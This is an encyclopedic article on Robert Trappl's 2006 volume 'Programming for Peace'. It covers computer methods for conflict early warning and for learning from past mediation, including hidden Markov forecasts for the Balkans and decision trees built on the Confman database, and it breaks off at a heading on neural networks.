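# Programming for Peace (2006), edited by Robert Trappl: computer methods for preventing and ending wars

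## The book, Trappl's argument for it and its reception

*Programming for Peace: Computer-Aided Methods for International Conflict Resolution and Prevention* is a collection of sixteen chapters on using databases, statistics and artificial intelligence (AI) to prevent or end wars. Springer published it in 2006 as the second volume of Advances in Group Decision and Negotiation, a series covering topics from labour bargaining to electronic commerce. The editor, Robert Trappl, is an Austrian AI researcher trained in electrical engineering, sociology and psychology. According to *Robert Trappl*, a profile from the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI) in Vienna, he led the institute and, for thirty years, headed the University of Vienna's department of medical cybernetics and artificial intelligence.

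Trappl (2006) sorts the chapters of *Programming for Peace* into three parts. Part I covers collecting information and analysing it statistically. The Heidelberg political scientist Frank Pfetsch ranks 162 states by how endangered they are and how well they can resolve conflicts, Margit Bussmann and colleagues ask whether free trade stabilises developing countries, and Heinz Krummenacher describes FAST, a Swiss early-warning system. Part II covers more complex computing methods, many of which learn patterns from news reports or records of past mediation. Part III is more theoretical, with a model of bargaining between states, a simulation of how emotion and personality affect decisions, and a story by Kirstie Bellman about a future peacemaking computer system. None of these chapters dealt with terrorism, so Trappl added a short one on it at the end. Most of the contributors worked in the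 United States, and the others worked in Austria, Canada, Germany, New Zealand and Switzerland.

### Three kinds of record

Much of the book depends on three kinds of record, which are easy to confuse because all of them can describe the same war. A conflict database is a table of past disputes or wars with one row per case. Its columns hold facts such as the issue, the parties, the deaths and the outcome, which somebody has coded by reading the history of the case and picking each value from a fixed list. Event data are more detailed. They list who did what to whom and on what date, and people or programs code them from news reports into categories such as "threaten" or "negotiate". A conflict management attempt is one recorded effort to settle a conflict, such as a mediation or a round of negotiation. The rows below describe an invented border dispute between two invented states.

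| Kind of record | What one row stands for | Invented row |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict database | A whole dispute | Norland and Sudland; 1971–1973; issue: territory; deaths: 2,400; outcome: ceasefire without settlement |
| Event data | One reported act | 14 March 1972; Norland; threaten; Sudland |
| Conflict management attempt | One effort to settle the dispute | Norland and Sudland, attempt 3; June 1972; mediation by a regional organisation; result: partial agreement |

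A war's row in the conflict database is complete only when the fighting has stopped. The row is useful for comparing wars but little use for following a crisis from week to week. Event data can be used for that, but they are voluminous and depend on what reporters noticed. In *Searching for patterns in political event sequences*, a study from Trappl's circle, Kovar, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2000) ran a search algorithm over a database of events among countries of the Persian Gulf region to find recurring sequences. To handle the volume, they spent part of their work on strategies for limiting the search to subsets of interest.

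Records of conflict management attempts are the most direct evidence on what a mediator might do, but many come from the same war. Confman, the New Zealand database used in several of the book's chapters, holds 333 conflicts and 5,066 attempts, each with 218 variables, according to *Artificial Intelligence for the Avoidance of Crises and Wars*, OFAI's account of the project behind the book. This is an average of about fifteen attempts per conflict. Attempts in the same war share the same enemies and often the same quarrel, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent trials would.

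### Why an AI researcher should work on peace

Trappl writes in the preface that defence agencies supported AI heavily from its beginnings in the 1950s in order to improve warfare. He argues that AI researchers must believe their field can deliver results, since otherwise they would be dishonest. If it can, he asks, why should they not try to use it for those who want to prevent or end a war?

Trappl has two kinds of user in mind, decision-makers in government and concerned groups outside it. According to OFAI's account of the project, the research might give solid arguments to political groups that justly oppose a government heading for war, and could also be used as a scientific tool for studying international relations.

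Chapter 1 opens with a June 2005 report from *The Economist* on atrocities against civilians in eastern Congo. Trappl then asks whether one can go back to "normal", and answers that it is not easy. He concludes that even someone who thinks computer-aided methods can contribute only "a tiny bit" to preventing such events has a duty to work on them.

Trappl adds that the duty is all the stronger because programs already exist that calculate a potential aggressor's risk of losses, and he gives the Dupuy Institute's Tactical, Numerical, Deterministic Model as an example. He does not explain why this strengthens the duty. The most likely reason is deterrence, since a government that sees beforehand the losses an attack would bring may drop the plan, and calculation can therefore already help prevent a war. He could also be making a point about fairness, that peacemakers ought to have software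 because war planners do. The deterrence reading fits better with his concession, at the end of the same sentence, that such programs may sometimes encourage intervention in an unjust war.

The step from honesty shows little more than that AI researchers have reason to try. Twenty years earlier, in *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, Trappl (1986) had listed some of the military work then under way in the United States: the identification of ships by microphones in harbours, land vehicles that steer themselves, and an assistant program for fighter pilots. Engineers can test a vehicle repeatedly on the same road and see where it goes wrong, but nobody can rerun a war with a different mediator, and there are too few wars for a program to learn much from them. So a researcher may honestly believe that AI works for the military and still doubt that it will work for peace. Whether it does is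 an empirical question that the chapters in Parts I and II have to settle.

The step from "a tiny bit" to a duty requires that the tools do more good than harm and that the same effort could not relieve more suffering elsewhere. Trappl argues for neither premise. This matters less than it might because the preface is modest, ending with the hope that the volume will reduce human suffering "at least a little bit". The argument gives some researchers a good reason to spend some of their time on the problem, but it would need more support to justify large public funding.

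Trappl adds that "Programming for Peace" should not mean "peace at any price", and that it could even mean war, where war is the way to a lasting peace. His example is the American decision to enter the war against Hitler's Germany and its allies, which he says nearly all Europeans welcomed wholeheartedly. The qualification is sensible, but it changes what the software has to achieve. If the aim were simply fewer wars or fewer deaths, success could be measured directly from a conflict database. If some wars are right and some settlements are wrong, however, somebody has to judge which ones, and coded facts about parties, deaths and outcomes are not enough to decide that.

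### The same forecast in the hands of an attacker

The concession about unjust wars invites the objection that a forecast is useful to anyone who can read it. A program that predicts heavy losses may restrain an aggressor, but with different numbers the same program will predict light losses and encourage the attack. The objection applies to more than models of battle. Pfetsch's chapter, as Trappl summarises it, identifies the states that are especially endangered and those that are especially secure. An aid agency could use such a list to decide where to send help first, but a hostile neighbour could use it to decide where to apply pressure.

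In 1986 Trappl noted a related danger in military expert systems, which are programs that reproduce the knowledge and reasoning of human specialists. A commander who relied on one would be easier for an opponent to predict than one who relied on human judgment, provided the opponent knew the system's rules and had the faster computers. Similarly, if a government were known to follow a program's advice on when to negotiate, an adversary with a copy of the program could plan around it.

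In the 2006 introduction, Trappl concedes the objection in half a sentence. He does not propose any restriction on who may use the methods or any way to tell peaceful users from others. The qualification about just wars makes the problem harder, if anything, because a government considering a justified intervention differs from one considering a conquest only in its cause, and both need the same estimate of losses.

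The book contains material for a partial reply. Armies already have people and programs to estimate the losses from an attack, so an open publication on conflict adds little to what they know, while a mediator or an opposition group may have had nothing. Some of the methods, such as advice on which kind of mediation has worked in similar disputes, are also more useful to someone who wants a settlement than to someone who wants territory, although a party that negotiates only to gain time might find such advice useful too. This reply applies best to the chapters on mediation and least to forecasts of a state's weakness. It also depends on a guess about who gains more from publication, and Trappl offers no evidence on that.

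In the earlier book, Trappl gave a different answer, about the researcher's own conduct. He wrote that AI researchers should ask about the potential impacts of their work before and during it, and then decide whether they can justifiably continue. He added that he would refuse to cooperate on some topics. This is a decent rule for choosing projects, but it doesn't limit what other people do with the results after publication.

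### From three Cold War proposals to a workshop in Vienna

Trappl's work on computer methods for peace began with his worry about military AI. In the early 1980s, increasingly troubled by the direction of the field, he persuaded the Austrian science ministry to pay for a study of its effects. As part of the study, AI researchers held a three-day meeting with the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis at Laxenburg, near Vienna. In the overview chapter of the resulting book, Trappl noted that more and more AI researchers were working on military projects, and proposed three projects on which American and Soviet scientists could work together instead.

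One was a program to translate between Russian and English, written by a mixed team and run on the computers of both countries. It could supply an authorised translation in advance or during an emergency exchange over the "hot line" (in fact a telex connection), which would help avoid ambiguous phrasing. Another was a shared model of the real world in the form of a semantic net, in which concepts are points and the relations between them are links. Building it would oblige the two sides to spell out what they meant by their terms, which might clear up differences in viewpoint and also uncover agreement. The net would also help the translation program. By 2006 Trappl was calling this shared model an intercultural knowledge base.

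The remaining proposal comes closest to the later book. Many crises have led to war, but not all. Trappl wanted a joint East-West team to study that history and use it to build an expert system for handling crises, which would help to prevent war or at least give the two governments a common basis for discussion. He admitted that this might sound naive "(and of course it is)", then asked how wise it was to build an expert system for a cruise missile, and whether the three projects might be worth the cost of a single missile. A separate short chapter, Trappl (1986), in *Reducing International Tension and Improving Mutual Understanding Through Artificial Intelligence*, is about the three approaches.

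Joint ownership would have partly protected these systems against use by an attacker. If Washington and Moscow had the same crisis program and knew its rules equally well, neither could use it to surprise the other. That protection is missing when anyone may consult a database and one side may run a program with it in private. In his 2006 introduction, Trappl mentions the three projects only as proposals from the history of the Cold War.

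Trappl recalls several programs that other researchers wrote in the same years on AI and foreign policy. Stuart Thorson and Donald Sylvan built an interactive model of President Kennedy's decisions in the Cuban missile crisis, which let users explore what might have happened otherwise. A program called UNCLESAM used rules to simulate how the United States made decisions about the Dominican Republic between 1961 and 1965. Dwain Mefford, who studied Soviet responses to crises in Eastern Europe, wrote a program that matched histories against cases and pieced together precedents for what might come next. These programs modeled a few episodes in detail. The data sets of the time were also small, and one that Trappl cites covered 30 crises between 1915 and 1975.

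The Vienna group moved away from this style. Its first efforts were, in Trappl's words, on "a more conceptual base", and it then turned increasingly to databases of conflicts and of attempts to manage them. It relied mainly on two methods, case-based reasoning and decision trees. Case-based reasoning means finding the past cases most similar to a new one and looking at what worked in them. A decision tree sorts cases through a sequence of learned questions and ends in a prediction. These methods had a practical advantage over the crisis expert system of 1986, because an expert system needs experts whose rules one can write down, and it is far from clear who has proven expertise in preventing wars. A learning program needs only a record of what people tried and how it turned out, although any gaps and errors in that record carry over into its results.

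OFAI dates the start of this project to 1992 and lists papers from the following years on subjects including case-based reasoning with Pfetsch's conflict database and the prediction of mediation outcomes. In one of them, a 1997 chapter in *Machine Learning and Case-Based Reasoning*, Trappl, Fürnkranz and colleagues reported results on conflict databases and described the aim as avoiding and ending crises and wars. Several later contributors to the book were already partners in the project, including the American event-data specialist Philip Schrodt, Pfetsch, and Jacob Bercovitch, who had begun Confman in New Zealand.

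The Austrian government provided the decisive funding. In 2000 the science ministry opened a tender called "Promoting Peace and Preventing Violence", and an international jury chose three of the 22 proposals, including Trappl's. Trappl writes in the preface that the grant let the group work for two years, extend Confman from 1995 to 2000, hold a workshop and prepare the volume. He thanks the Austrian taxpayers for it. He also thanks Heinz Fischer, the minister who had approved the 1980s grant for the study of AI's effects.

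Fourteen scientists took part in the two-day workshop: seven from the United States, three from Austria, two from Germany and one each from England and Switzerland. According to OFAI, its purpose was to get expert comment on the project's methods and results and to exchange other ideas. The talks ranged from newswire analysis to scenario building. The participants thought their discussion papers deserved a larger audience, so they expanded them into chapters, and some researchers who had been unable to attend also contributed. The book is uneven because a group that wanted outside opinions on its own work invited people with quite different methods. The chapters share a purpose more than data or a test of success.

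### Publication and reception

Springer published Trappl's *Programming for Peace* in hardcover on 21 December 2005, with a 2006 copyright date, and released an electronic edition in March 2006. OFAI put the table of contents and the first chapter online for free. A softcover edition came out in November 2014.

No scholarly review of the book appears to exist. *Books reviewed, by author*, the review index of the social simulation journal JASSS, lists a volume on artificial personalities that Trappl co-edited in 1997, but not this one. The lack of reviews is weak evidence about quality, since reviewers pass over many edited volumes and this one fell between political science and computer science. But it does mean that the book's claims have not had the public criticism that reviews in both fields would have given them. There is also little evidence from practitioners. OFAI says of the software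 for finding similar crises that "at least political scientists seem to like it", and adds that experts still had to test how useful it was before a wider release.

In May 2021 OFAI announced an online lecture by Trappl under the book's full title, moderated by Markus Kornprobst, a professor of international relations at the Vienna School of International Studies. The lecture was part of a public series on peaceful change, whose events the school streams live and keeps on YouTube, according to the school's *ÖFG Peaceful Change public events*. OFAI's profile of Trappl still lists how to help people prevent or end a war among his research questions, along with how to design ethical systems for robots.

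Branka Panic and Paige Arthur have since written on the same theme in *AI for Peace*. Farquhar (2024), in *Book Review*, recommends it as a primer for policymakers and scholars and praises its practical examples and attention to ethics. Panic and Arthur write for readers without technical training, whereas most of Trappl's contributors wrote for fellow researchers.

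## Forecasting where violence will break out

An early warning is a forecast that violence is likely, made soon enough for someone to act on it. Researchers can estimate which countries are at risk from conditions that change slowly, such as a country's wealth or form of government. They can also follow event data from week to week for signs that a quarrel is getting worse. Slow indicators exist for almost every country, but they change too little from month to month to show when fighting will start. Event data may show this, but they include only events that get reported. Schrodt and Gerner note in *Analyzing International Event Data* (2000) that one early data project made a report in a reputable public source part of its definition of an event.

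### Country indicators

Country Indicators for Foreign Policy (CIFP), a project at Carleton University in Canada, relies on indicators that change slowly. According to Trappl's summary of their chapter, David Carment and colleagues collect statistics on countries' political, economic, social and cultural conditions, and present them as global overviews, comparisons by issue and measures of each country's performance. They look for latent conflict potential, meaning conditions in which a dispute could turn violent even if none has yet. Wulf and Debiel (2009), in *Conflict Early Warning and Response Mechanisms*, distinguish CIFP from plain rankings such as the Failed States Index because its assessments are also meant to guide a response.

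Pfetsch, also in Trappl's volume, ranks 162 countries by comparing the challenges that endanger each country with the support that makes it more secure. The gap between them measures the government's freedom to deal with a conflict. He separately classes each regime as democratic, transitory or autocratic, using data on political competition, how openly leaders are chosen and the limits on executive power. He then compares the results with the conflicts of 1945 to 2000 in KOSIMO, a database built under his direction that includes non-violent disputes. Democracies score distinctly higher on his index of ability to resolve conflicts. At least 30 states are missing because they had fewer than half a million people or lacked data.

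The ranking is better at describing the past half-century than at forecasting the next decade. Pfetsch compares countries' capacities with conflicts from the same period, so a low score may partly result from war, which can wreck the institutions a government depends on. Testing whether the index can warn of violence would require computing it from data up to, say, 1980 and checking whether the lowest-ranked states had more violence afterwards.

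Margit Bussmann, Harald Scheuthle and Gerald Schneider address timing more directly in a study of 90 developing countries from 1978 to 1997. They asked whether free trade lowers the risk of political instability and whether the process of opening an economy raises it. According to Trappl's summary, free trade reduced political violence in the long term but had no effect in the short term, and the data did not support the idea that countries are more fragile while they liberalise. The finding could matter to a finance ministry planning ten years ahead, but it is of little use to a diplomat who needs a forecast for next month.

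In *Früherkennung von bewaffneten Konflikten*, a Viennese comparison of warning systems, Khittel and Pospisil (2010) reach the same view of country rankings in general. They argue that rankings can identify risks but can hardly predict when a particular event will occur, and they attribute this to how rankings are built, not to poor workmanship.

### FAST, a mixed system

The Swiss system FAST combined event data with the judgement of people who knew the countries. Its name is a German acronym for early analysis of tensions and fact-finding. Swiss officials wanted such a system after the Rwandan genocide, and the research institute swisspeace ran it for a number of development agencies from 1998 to 2008. Its staff followed developments daily, analysed event data every week and sent a fact-finding mission to each country every year. They could also consult a standing network of outside experts.

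Heinz Krummenacher, who wrote the book's chapter on FAST, later explained how it collected and used event data in *Economic and Environmental Early Warning for Confidence Building and Conflict Prevention* (2011), a discussion paper for a European security conference. He wrote that local informants reported each event that seemed relevant to peace or conflict. Coders assigned it a type and recorded details including who did it, to whom, where, over what issue and how credible the report was. Each event then received a value on the Goldstein scale, which runs from −10 for the most hostile acts to 8.3 for the most cooperative. Adding up these values by week or month gave a curve of tension that analysts could extend into the future. FAST drew separate curves for conflict and cooperation, which was sensible because a few friendly meetings could cancel out an attack in a single total.

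FAST used informants because news agencies report little from remote places. Khittel and Pospisil point out that informants could also create the opposite problem, because one who reports everything makes a quiet district look busy. FAST therefore gave them criteria for what to include. By the end, the database held more than 160,000 events from 24 countries. There is much less evidence on how well the forecasts worked. Krummenacher shows a forecast for Nepal between 2003 and 2005, which was slightly more optimistic than what happened. One example is not enough to show how often FAST missed an outbreak or raised a false alarm.

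FAST closed in 2008. Patrick Meier, who had worked at swisspeace, writes in iRevolutions' *From Crowdsourcing Crisis Information to Crowdseeding Conflict Zones* that it ran out of funding. Khittel and Pospisil, drawing on a 2009 interview with Krummenacher, write that the funders left partly because the local networks were expensive. The development agencies that paid for them plan years ahead, and FAST's warnings covered too short a period to change those plans. The agencies also came to prefer their own experts or intelligence reports, and political quarrels contributed to their withdrawal. Krummenacher had reason to blame the funders rather than the forecasts, but Wulf and Debiel also cite FAST's closure as a sign that systems which failed to adapt to their users were losing ground. Most of the informant networks then collapsed, and only those in the North Caucasus and part of Sri Lanka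 found other funding.

### Schrodt's forecast for the Balkans

Philip Schrodt's chapter tests a purely event-based method on the former Yugoslavia from January 1991 to January 1999. He converted the lead sentences of Reuters news stories into event data using the World Events Interaction Survey (WEIS) scheme, which has 22 main categories. He then used hidden Markov models to determine whether the latest events were more like those that preceded violent weeks or those that preceded quiet ones.

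In a hidden Markov model, unobserved states follow one another with fixed probabilities and produce the observed events. Schrodt (1997) introduces the method in *Pattern Recognition of International Crises using Hidden Markov Models* with an example from speech recognition. A bank's telephone system has one model for each digit. When a customer says a digit, the system computes how probable the sounds would be under each model and picks the digit whose model fits best. With event data, event categories replace the sounds, and the hidden states correspond roughly to phases of a crisis. A stable peace produces mostly cooperative events, an escalation produces accusations and threats, and open hostilities produce attacks.

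The model contains two sets of numbers. The transition probabilities give the chance of moving from one state to another, and the symbol probabilities give the chance of seeing each type of event in each state. An invented example with two states, calm and tense, shows how the comparison works. Suppose that in the calm state 70% of events are "negotiate" and 30% "threaten", while in the tense state 20% are "negotiate" and 80% "threaten". Both models start in the calm state. In the model for the run-up to quiet weeks, the chance of turning tense before the next event is 10%. In the model for the run-up to violent weeks it is 50%. The news then brings a negotiation followed by a threat:

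- Quiet model: 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.245
- Violent model: 0.7 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.385

The violent model fits better, so the forecast is "high conflict". With real sequences the probabilities become tiny, but only their relative size matters.

An algorithm sets the numbers in Schrodt's models. It adjusts them step by step to make the example sequences as probable as it can, but it may settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. For the Balkans, Schrodt drew eight random examples of 100 events each, which he called templates, from one, three or six months before high-conflict weeks, and did the same for low-conflict weeks. He trained a separate model on each set.

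He had already tried the method on southern Lebanon, where it found about half of the tit-for-tat escalations between 1979 and 1997, with one false positive. But the escalations it found included all six used to train it, and the measure of fit was useless as an early warning because it depended too much on how many days had passed without events.

### What the accuracy figures mean

The abstract of the 2000 conference version, in Parus Analytics' *Forecasting Papers*, gives the results for the Balkans. Schrodt selected models under three weightings: one treated all errors alike, one penalised false alarms and one penalised misses. The unweighted models and those selected with a penalty for false alarms were right in about 80% of weeks. They predicted only about 25% of the high-conflict weeks, and about 60% of their alarms were correct. The models selected with a penalty for misses predicted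 85% of high-conflict weeks three and six months ahead and 92% one month ahead, but only about 30% of their alarms were correct and their overall accuracy fell to about 50%.

Whether 80% accuracy is good depends on the base rate, which here is the share of weeks that are high-conflict. The abstract does not give it, but the other figures imply it. If H weeks in every 100 are high-conflict, the unweighted model misses 0.75H of them and catches 0.25H. Since four in ten of its alarms are wrong, it also raises about 0.17H false alarms. Its errors total about 0.92H, and at 80% accuracy they must equal 20, so H is about 22. The same calculation for the models that penalised misses gives about 23, which suggests that the reported percentages are consistent with each other.

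The table below is a calculation from these rounded figures, not a result Schrodt published. It uses the 85% rate for the models that penalised misses.

| Forecasting rule | High weeks caught | High weeks missed | False alarms | Low weeks right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecast "low" | 0 | 22 | 0 | 78 | 78% |
| Unweighted model | 6 | 16 | 4 | 74 | 80% |
| Model that penalises misses | 19 | 3 | 44 | 34 | 53% |

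The unweighted model's overall accuracy is almost no evidence of skill, because forecasting "low" every week for Yugoslavia would have been right 78% of the time. Its alarms are better evidence, since about 60% of them were right, compared with the 22% expected from alarms raised at random. But the model raised so few alarms that most of the violence came without warning.

When the model that penalises misses raises an alarm, it is right 30% of the time, not far above the 22% expected by chance. It is more useful when it raises no alarm, because only about 3 of those 37 weeks (8%) turn out violent. An aid organisation could use such a model to decide when it is fairly safe to send a convoy.

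The choice between the models also depends on how bad each kind of error is. The model that penalises misses catches 13 more violent weeks than the unweighted model but raises 40 more false alarms, so it is better than the unweighted model if missing a violent week is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is more than about eleven times as bad, staying on alert every week is better than using the models. A miss may well be that bad for an organisation with people in the line of fire.

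The templates came from the whole eight years, so a forecast for 1993 could draw on events from 1998, which a real forecast could not do. This is a limited problem, because models that used templates from only the previous year usually did about as well. A more serious problem is that accuracy fell by only about 2% to 4% at the longer horizons, and Schrodt found no clear difference between the one-month and six-month models. Signs of a build-up to an attack should be much clearer one month before it than six months before. The models were therefore more likely detecting whether Yugoslavia was in a generally violent period, which people who read newspapers also knew.

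Schrodt examined the models to see what they were responding to and found statistically significant differences but no neat pattern. One reason he gives is the number of parameters to estimate. By the formula in his 1997 paper, a five-state model with 22 event categories has 118 parameters, but eight templates contain only 800 events, with some categories hardly represented. Simpler models lost little overall accuracy and predicted the high-conflict periods substantially better. Williams, Hermansen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Hidden Markov Models for Latent Variable Labeling Assignments in Conflict Research*, later judged that earlier hidden Markov studies of news events were mostly uninterpretable, though useful for forecasting. They instead used counts of battle deaths to study how ceasefires affect a conflict.

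### Wavelets and state-space models

Devika Subramanian and Richard Stoll propose a research programme in their chapter and report one exploratory test. As Trappl summarises it, they want to extract events automatically from online media, then try to predict serious international conflict purely from patterns in earlier events. They would separately model how conflicts escalate. For the test, they applied a wavelet analysis to hand-coded event data on the Cold War from 1966 to 1978.

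A wavelet analysis breaks a series of numbers into changes of different lengths and shows when each occurred. In its simplest form, it subtracts the average of one stretch of weeks from the average of the next, then repeats this with longer and longer stretches. Short stretches reveal sudden shocks, and long ones reveal gradual shifts such as détente. The changes that Subramanian and Stoll found corresponded closely to the key historical events of the period. This is a useful check on the data because it shows that coded news reports preserve the broad course of events. It is not yet a forecast, because a large difference between two stretches becomes visible only after the second has begun. Someone who already knows the history can also usually find an important event near any peak.

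Will Lowe's chapter deals with the statistics underneath such work. He proposes state-space models, which he expects to allow more realistic models of event data. Like a hidden Markov model, a state-space model assumes something unobserved behind the events, but here it is typically a quantity that can take any value, such as the level of hostility between two governments. In a simple version, this week's hostility *x* depends on last week's, and the observed score *y* is a noisy reading of it:

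*x*(*t*) = *a* · *x*(*t* − 1) + random change

*y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + reporting error

The second equation makes the model attractive for event data. A week with few reports of fighting may have been peaceful, or the reporters may have been elsewhere. The model can treat a single odd week as probable error without discarding it. Lowe's proposal addresses a weakness in scales that treat every news report as accurate, but Trappl mentions no test in his summary of whether it improves forecasts.

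### Warnings that nobody acts on

Better statistics will not help if governments ignore the forecasts. In *Early Warning and Early Response*, Matveeva (2006) argued that the added value of early warning was still unproven, because past predictions had been inaccurate and responses had little connection with the warnings. Wulf and Debiel found that regional organisations often fail to act in time even when they have the information, because their members disagree, hesitate to interfere in another state's affairs or lack the means to intervene.

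In a 1998 conference paper, Schrodt and Deborah Gerner listed six ways in which early warning fails: strategic deception, conventional concealment, institutional ignorance, reflexive response, exogenous shifts and systemic complexity. Several of these, such as deception and sudden outside changes, would defeat a forecaster however attentive the government was. Schrodt and Gerner added that those who receive a warning also face cognitive, bureaucratic and political constraints.

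Schrodt and Gerner replied that early warning would probably remain scattered among universities, non-governmental groups and international bodies, and that this need not be a weakness. Information was becoming easier to get, so they thought many small projects could do the work and might even do it better than one central office. These projects needed more credibility and visibility, and Schrodt and Gerner cited the Forum on Early Warning and Early Response (FEWER) as an example of how to provide them. FEWER went bankrupt in 2004, as Matveeva reports, although some local groups it had helped to start survived. FAST closed in 2008. Schrodt and Gerner were right that outsiders could produce warnings, but they underestimated how hard it would be to secure lasting funding.

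False alarms are one problem, because a ministry that received 63 alarms in 100 weeks, 44 of them wrong, would have good reason to stop reading them. Useful warnings can also be counted as false alarms. Schrodt observes that analysts often make a prediction to keep it from coming true, and if a warning leads to mediation that prevents violence, the forecast is scored as wrong.

### Forecasting since the book

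Reported accuracy has risen since 2006, but the figures are hard to compare because they depend partly on how common conflict is in the data. By 2009 the Political Instability Task Force, an American project on civil war and state failure, claimed a predictive capacity of 80% to 90%, according to Wulf and Debiel. In 2011 Vito D'Orazio, James Yonamine and Schrodt compared 12-week event sequences from 29 Asian countries. They measured how far each sequence departed from the average run-up to peace, and forecast the outbreak of conflict within a country one and two months ahead with more than 75% accuracy. Their data contained 53 sequences that led to conflict and about 100 that led to peace, so always forecasting peace would have been right about 65% of the time. Outside the sample, outbreaks are far rarer than one in three.

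Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, show how common false alarms become when the event is rare. In one row of a table on the outbreak of civil wars, the forecasts correctly predict 15 of 33 outbreaks but also produce 256 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eighteen is right. Ward and colleagues had more success with monthly forecasts that also take account of a country's neighbours and other ties, and they describe these as highly accurate up to six months ahead.

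ViEWS, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, is among the best-known current systems. Every month it publishes new forecasts for up to three years ahead. Schrodt's models gave a plain "high" or "low", but forecasters increasingly give probabilities for a range of possible outcomes. One can check such forecasts by seeing whether violence follows in about a fifth of the cases given a 20% chance. A user worried about missing an outbreak can then act at 10%, and one worried about false alarms can wait for 60%, with the same model. Markov models related to Schrodt's remain among the better performers.

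Recent fighting is still the strongest predictor of more fighting. A model based only on which countries were at war last month can score well, so a new system has to beat both that model and the rule of always forecasting peace. Violence is harder to forecast in countries that have long been peaceful, because there are few such outbreaks to learn from, but prevention would be most valuable there.

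Governments now use such forecasts routinely. According to EUISS (2024), the European Union's institute for security studies, the EU's early-warning system combines quantitative risk forecasts with diplomatic reporting and intelligence. Its weakness is that it has no mechanism for sustaining preventive action. The institute recommends agreeing in advance on what response a warning should trigger and setting aside money for that response.

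## Learning from past mediation and negotiation

A government that believes a warning still has to choose a response. If it wants to mediate, it must decide whom to send, when to send them and what they should try to do. Trappl's group worked mainly on these decisions, using records of what earlier mediators and negotiators had tried. Researchers knew much less about mediation than about why wars begin. Bercovitch and Regan, in *The Structure of International Conflict Management*, noted that a 1993 review of hundreds of studies on war still showed how little anyone knew about ending or managing conflicts.

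### What Confman records

Bercovitch began the Confman database at the University of Canterbury in the mid-1980s as a chronological account of international conflicts since 1945. Later work on it concentrated on the conditions under which mediation and negotiation succeed. According to Trappl's summary of the chapter he wrote with Bercovitch, they define conflict operationally, so that different coders pick out the same cases, and describe variables on the parties and on each effort to settle the dispute. OFAI considered Confman the most comprehensive database of its kind even before the team extended its coverage to 2000.

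What a program learns from such a table depends on what the coders count as success. Clayton and Gleditsch (2014), in *Will We See Helping Hands?*, used a related data set on civil wars, which Bercovitch helped to compile, and counted a mediation as successful if it produced a full settlement, a partial one or just an agreement about the process. They concede that this measure leaves out whether the peace lasted, and they cite research suggesting that mediated agreements often hold less well than those the parties reach alone. A program trained on this measure would learn what gets agreements signed, and a mediator who followed its advice might get an agreement that soon fails.

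### How a decision tree is learned

To build a decision tree from Confman, an algorithm starts with all the attempts in one group and looks for the variable that best separates the successes from the failures. It needs a measure of how mixed a group is. The usual one is entropy, where *p* is the share of successes:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 when half the attempts succeeded and 0 when all had the same result. An invented table of 100 attempts, 40 of them successful, has an entropy of 0.97. Splitting it by the number of deaths gives 50 attempts in less deadly disputes, of which 30 succeeded, and 50 in deadlier ones, of which 10 succeeded. The average entropy of the two groups is 0.85, a reduction of 0.12. Splitting the table by type of mediator gives two groups of 50, with 22 and 18 successes, and reduces entropy by less than 0.01. The algorithm therefore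 puts the number of deaths at the top of the tree. It then repeats the search inside each group, where the type of mediator may matter.

If the algorithm runs long enough, it can find a path to the right answer for almost every case in the table, including cases whose outcomes were due to luck. In *Predicting Interstate Conflict Outcomes Using a Bootstrapped ID3*, Schrodt (1991) measured this problem using an older data set on the management of conflicts between states, with 38 variables. He grew many trees from randomly chosen subsets of the data and found that five variables or fewer predicted almost as well as all 38. Trees using those few variables were right in 95% to 100% of cases when he fitted them to the whole data set, but in only 50% to 60% of cases they had not been trained on, which is the relevant figure for a mediator facing a new crisis.

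In a study of which factors influence the success of international mediation, Wickboldt, Bercovitch and Piramuthu (1999) also reduced the number of variables before growing trees. This is a sensible precaution with a table like Confman, because an algorithm with 218 variables to choose from will nearly always find one that happens to fit a small group of cases.

### The Cold War and after

Trappl's team first grew a tree from all of Confman to find the factors most important for success. It then grew separate trees for 1945–1989 and 1990–2000. These two trees differed significantly, and according to OFAI the later one predicted better. Trappl says the team chose this dividing date because the fall of the Berlin Wall marked the change from two superpowers to one.

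The end of the Cold War may well have made outcomes easier to predict. Before 1990, a local peace effort might fail because Washington or Moscow wanted the war to go on, and a coder recording the facts of the dispute could easily miss this. With less interference from either, the recorded facts would explain more of the result.

But accuracy also depends on the base rate, as it did with the forecasts for the Balkans. If success became much more common after 1990, a rule of always predicting success would have become more accurate too. Mediation changed greatly around this time. In Clayton and Gleditsch's data on civil wars, mediation began in about 11% of the conflict years from 1946 to 1992 and in about 26% of those from 1993 to 2003. The project team itself added the cases after 1995, so a change in coding habits may also have contributed to the difference.

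Both trees may also have learned to identify individual wars, since Confman has about fifteen attempts per conflict. Suppose 13 of the 15 attempts in one war failed, and a researcher randomly divides all the attempts into training and test data. Most of this war's attempts will be in the training data, so the algorithm can learn to identify the war by its region, parties and issue. The tree will then predict failure for the war's remaining attempts and usually be right, but it will not help with a war that has just begun. A researcher can avoid this by keeping all attempts from one war together, or by training on earlier years and testing on later ones. OFAI's account of the project does not report the trees' accuracy or how the team divided its cases, so the better prediction after 1989 may come partly from a few long wars with many attempts each.

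The 1990s were also an unusual decade. A United States Institute of Peace paper on the crisis of peacemaking (USIP, 2025) reports that peace agreements outnumbered new conflicts from roughly 1989 to 2001, but that peacemaking has been less successful in the last 15 years. States now do more of the mediating and international organisations do less. If the end of the Cold War changed the tree, these later changes have probably altered it again, and the tree that predicted best in 2006 may now predict poorly.

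The team also built trees for different regions, and some of these predicted better than the tree for the 1990s. OFAI suggests that decision-makers could use them to see which conditions favour success in each region. Regional differences are plausible, but with several trees, each based on fewer cases, some will score well by luck. If five regional trees were all truly 65% accurate and the team tested each on 100 independent cases, the best of the five would typically score about 70%.

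### Neural networks

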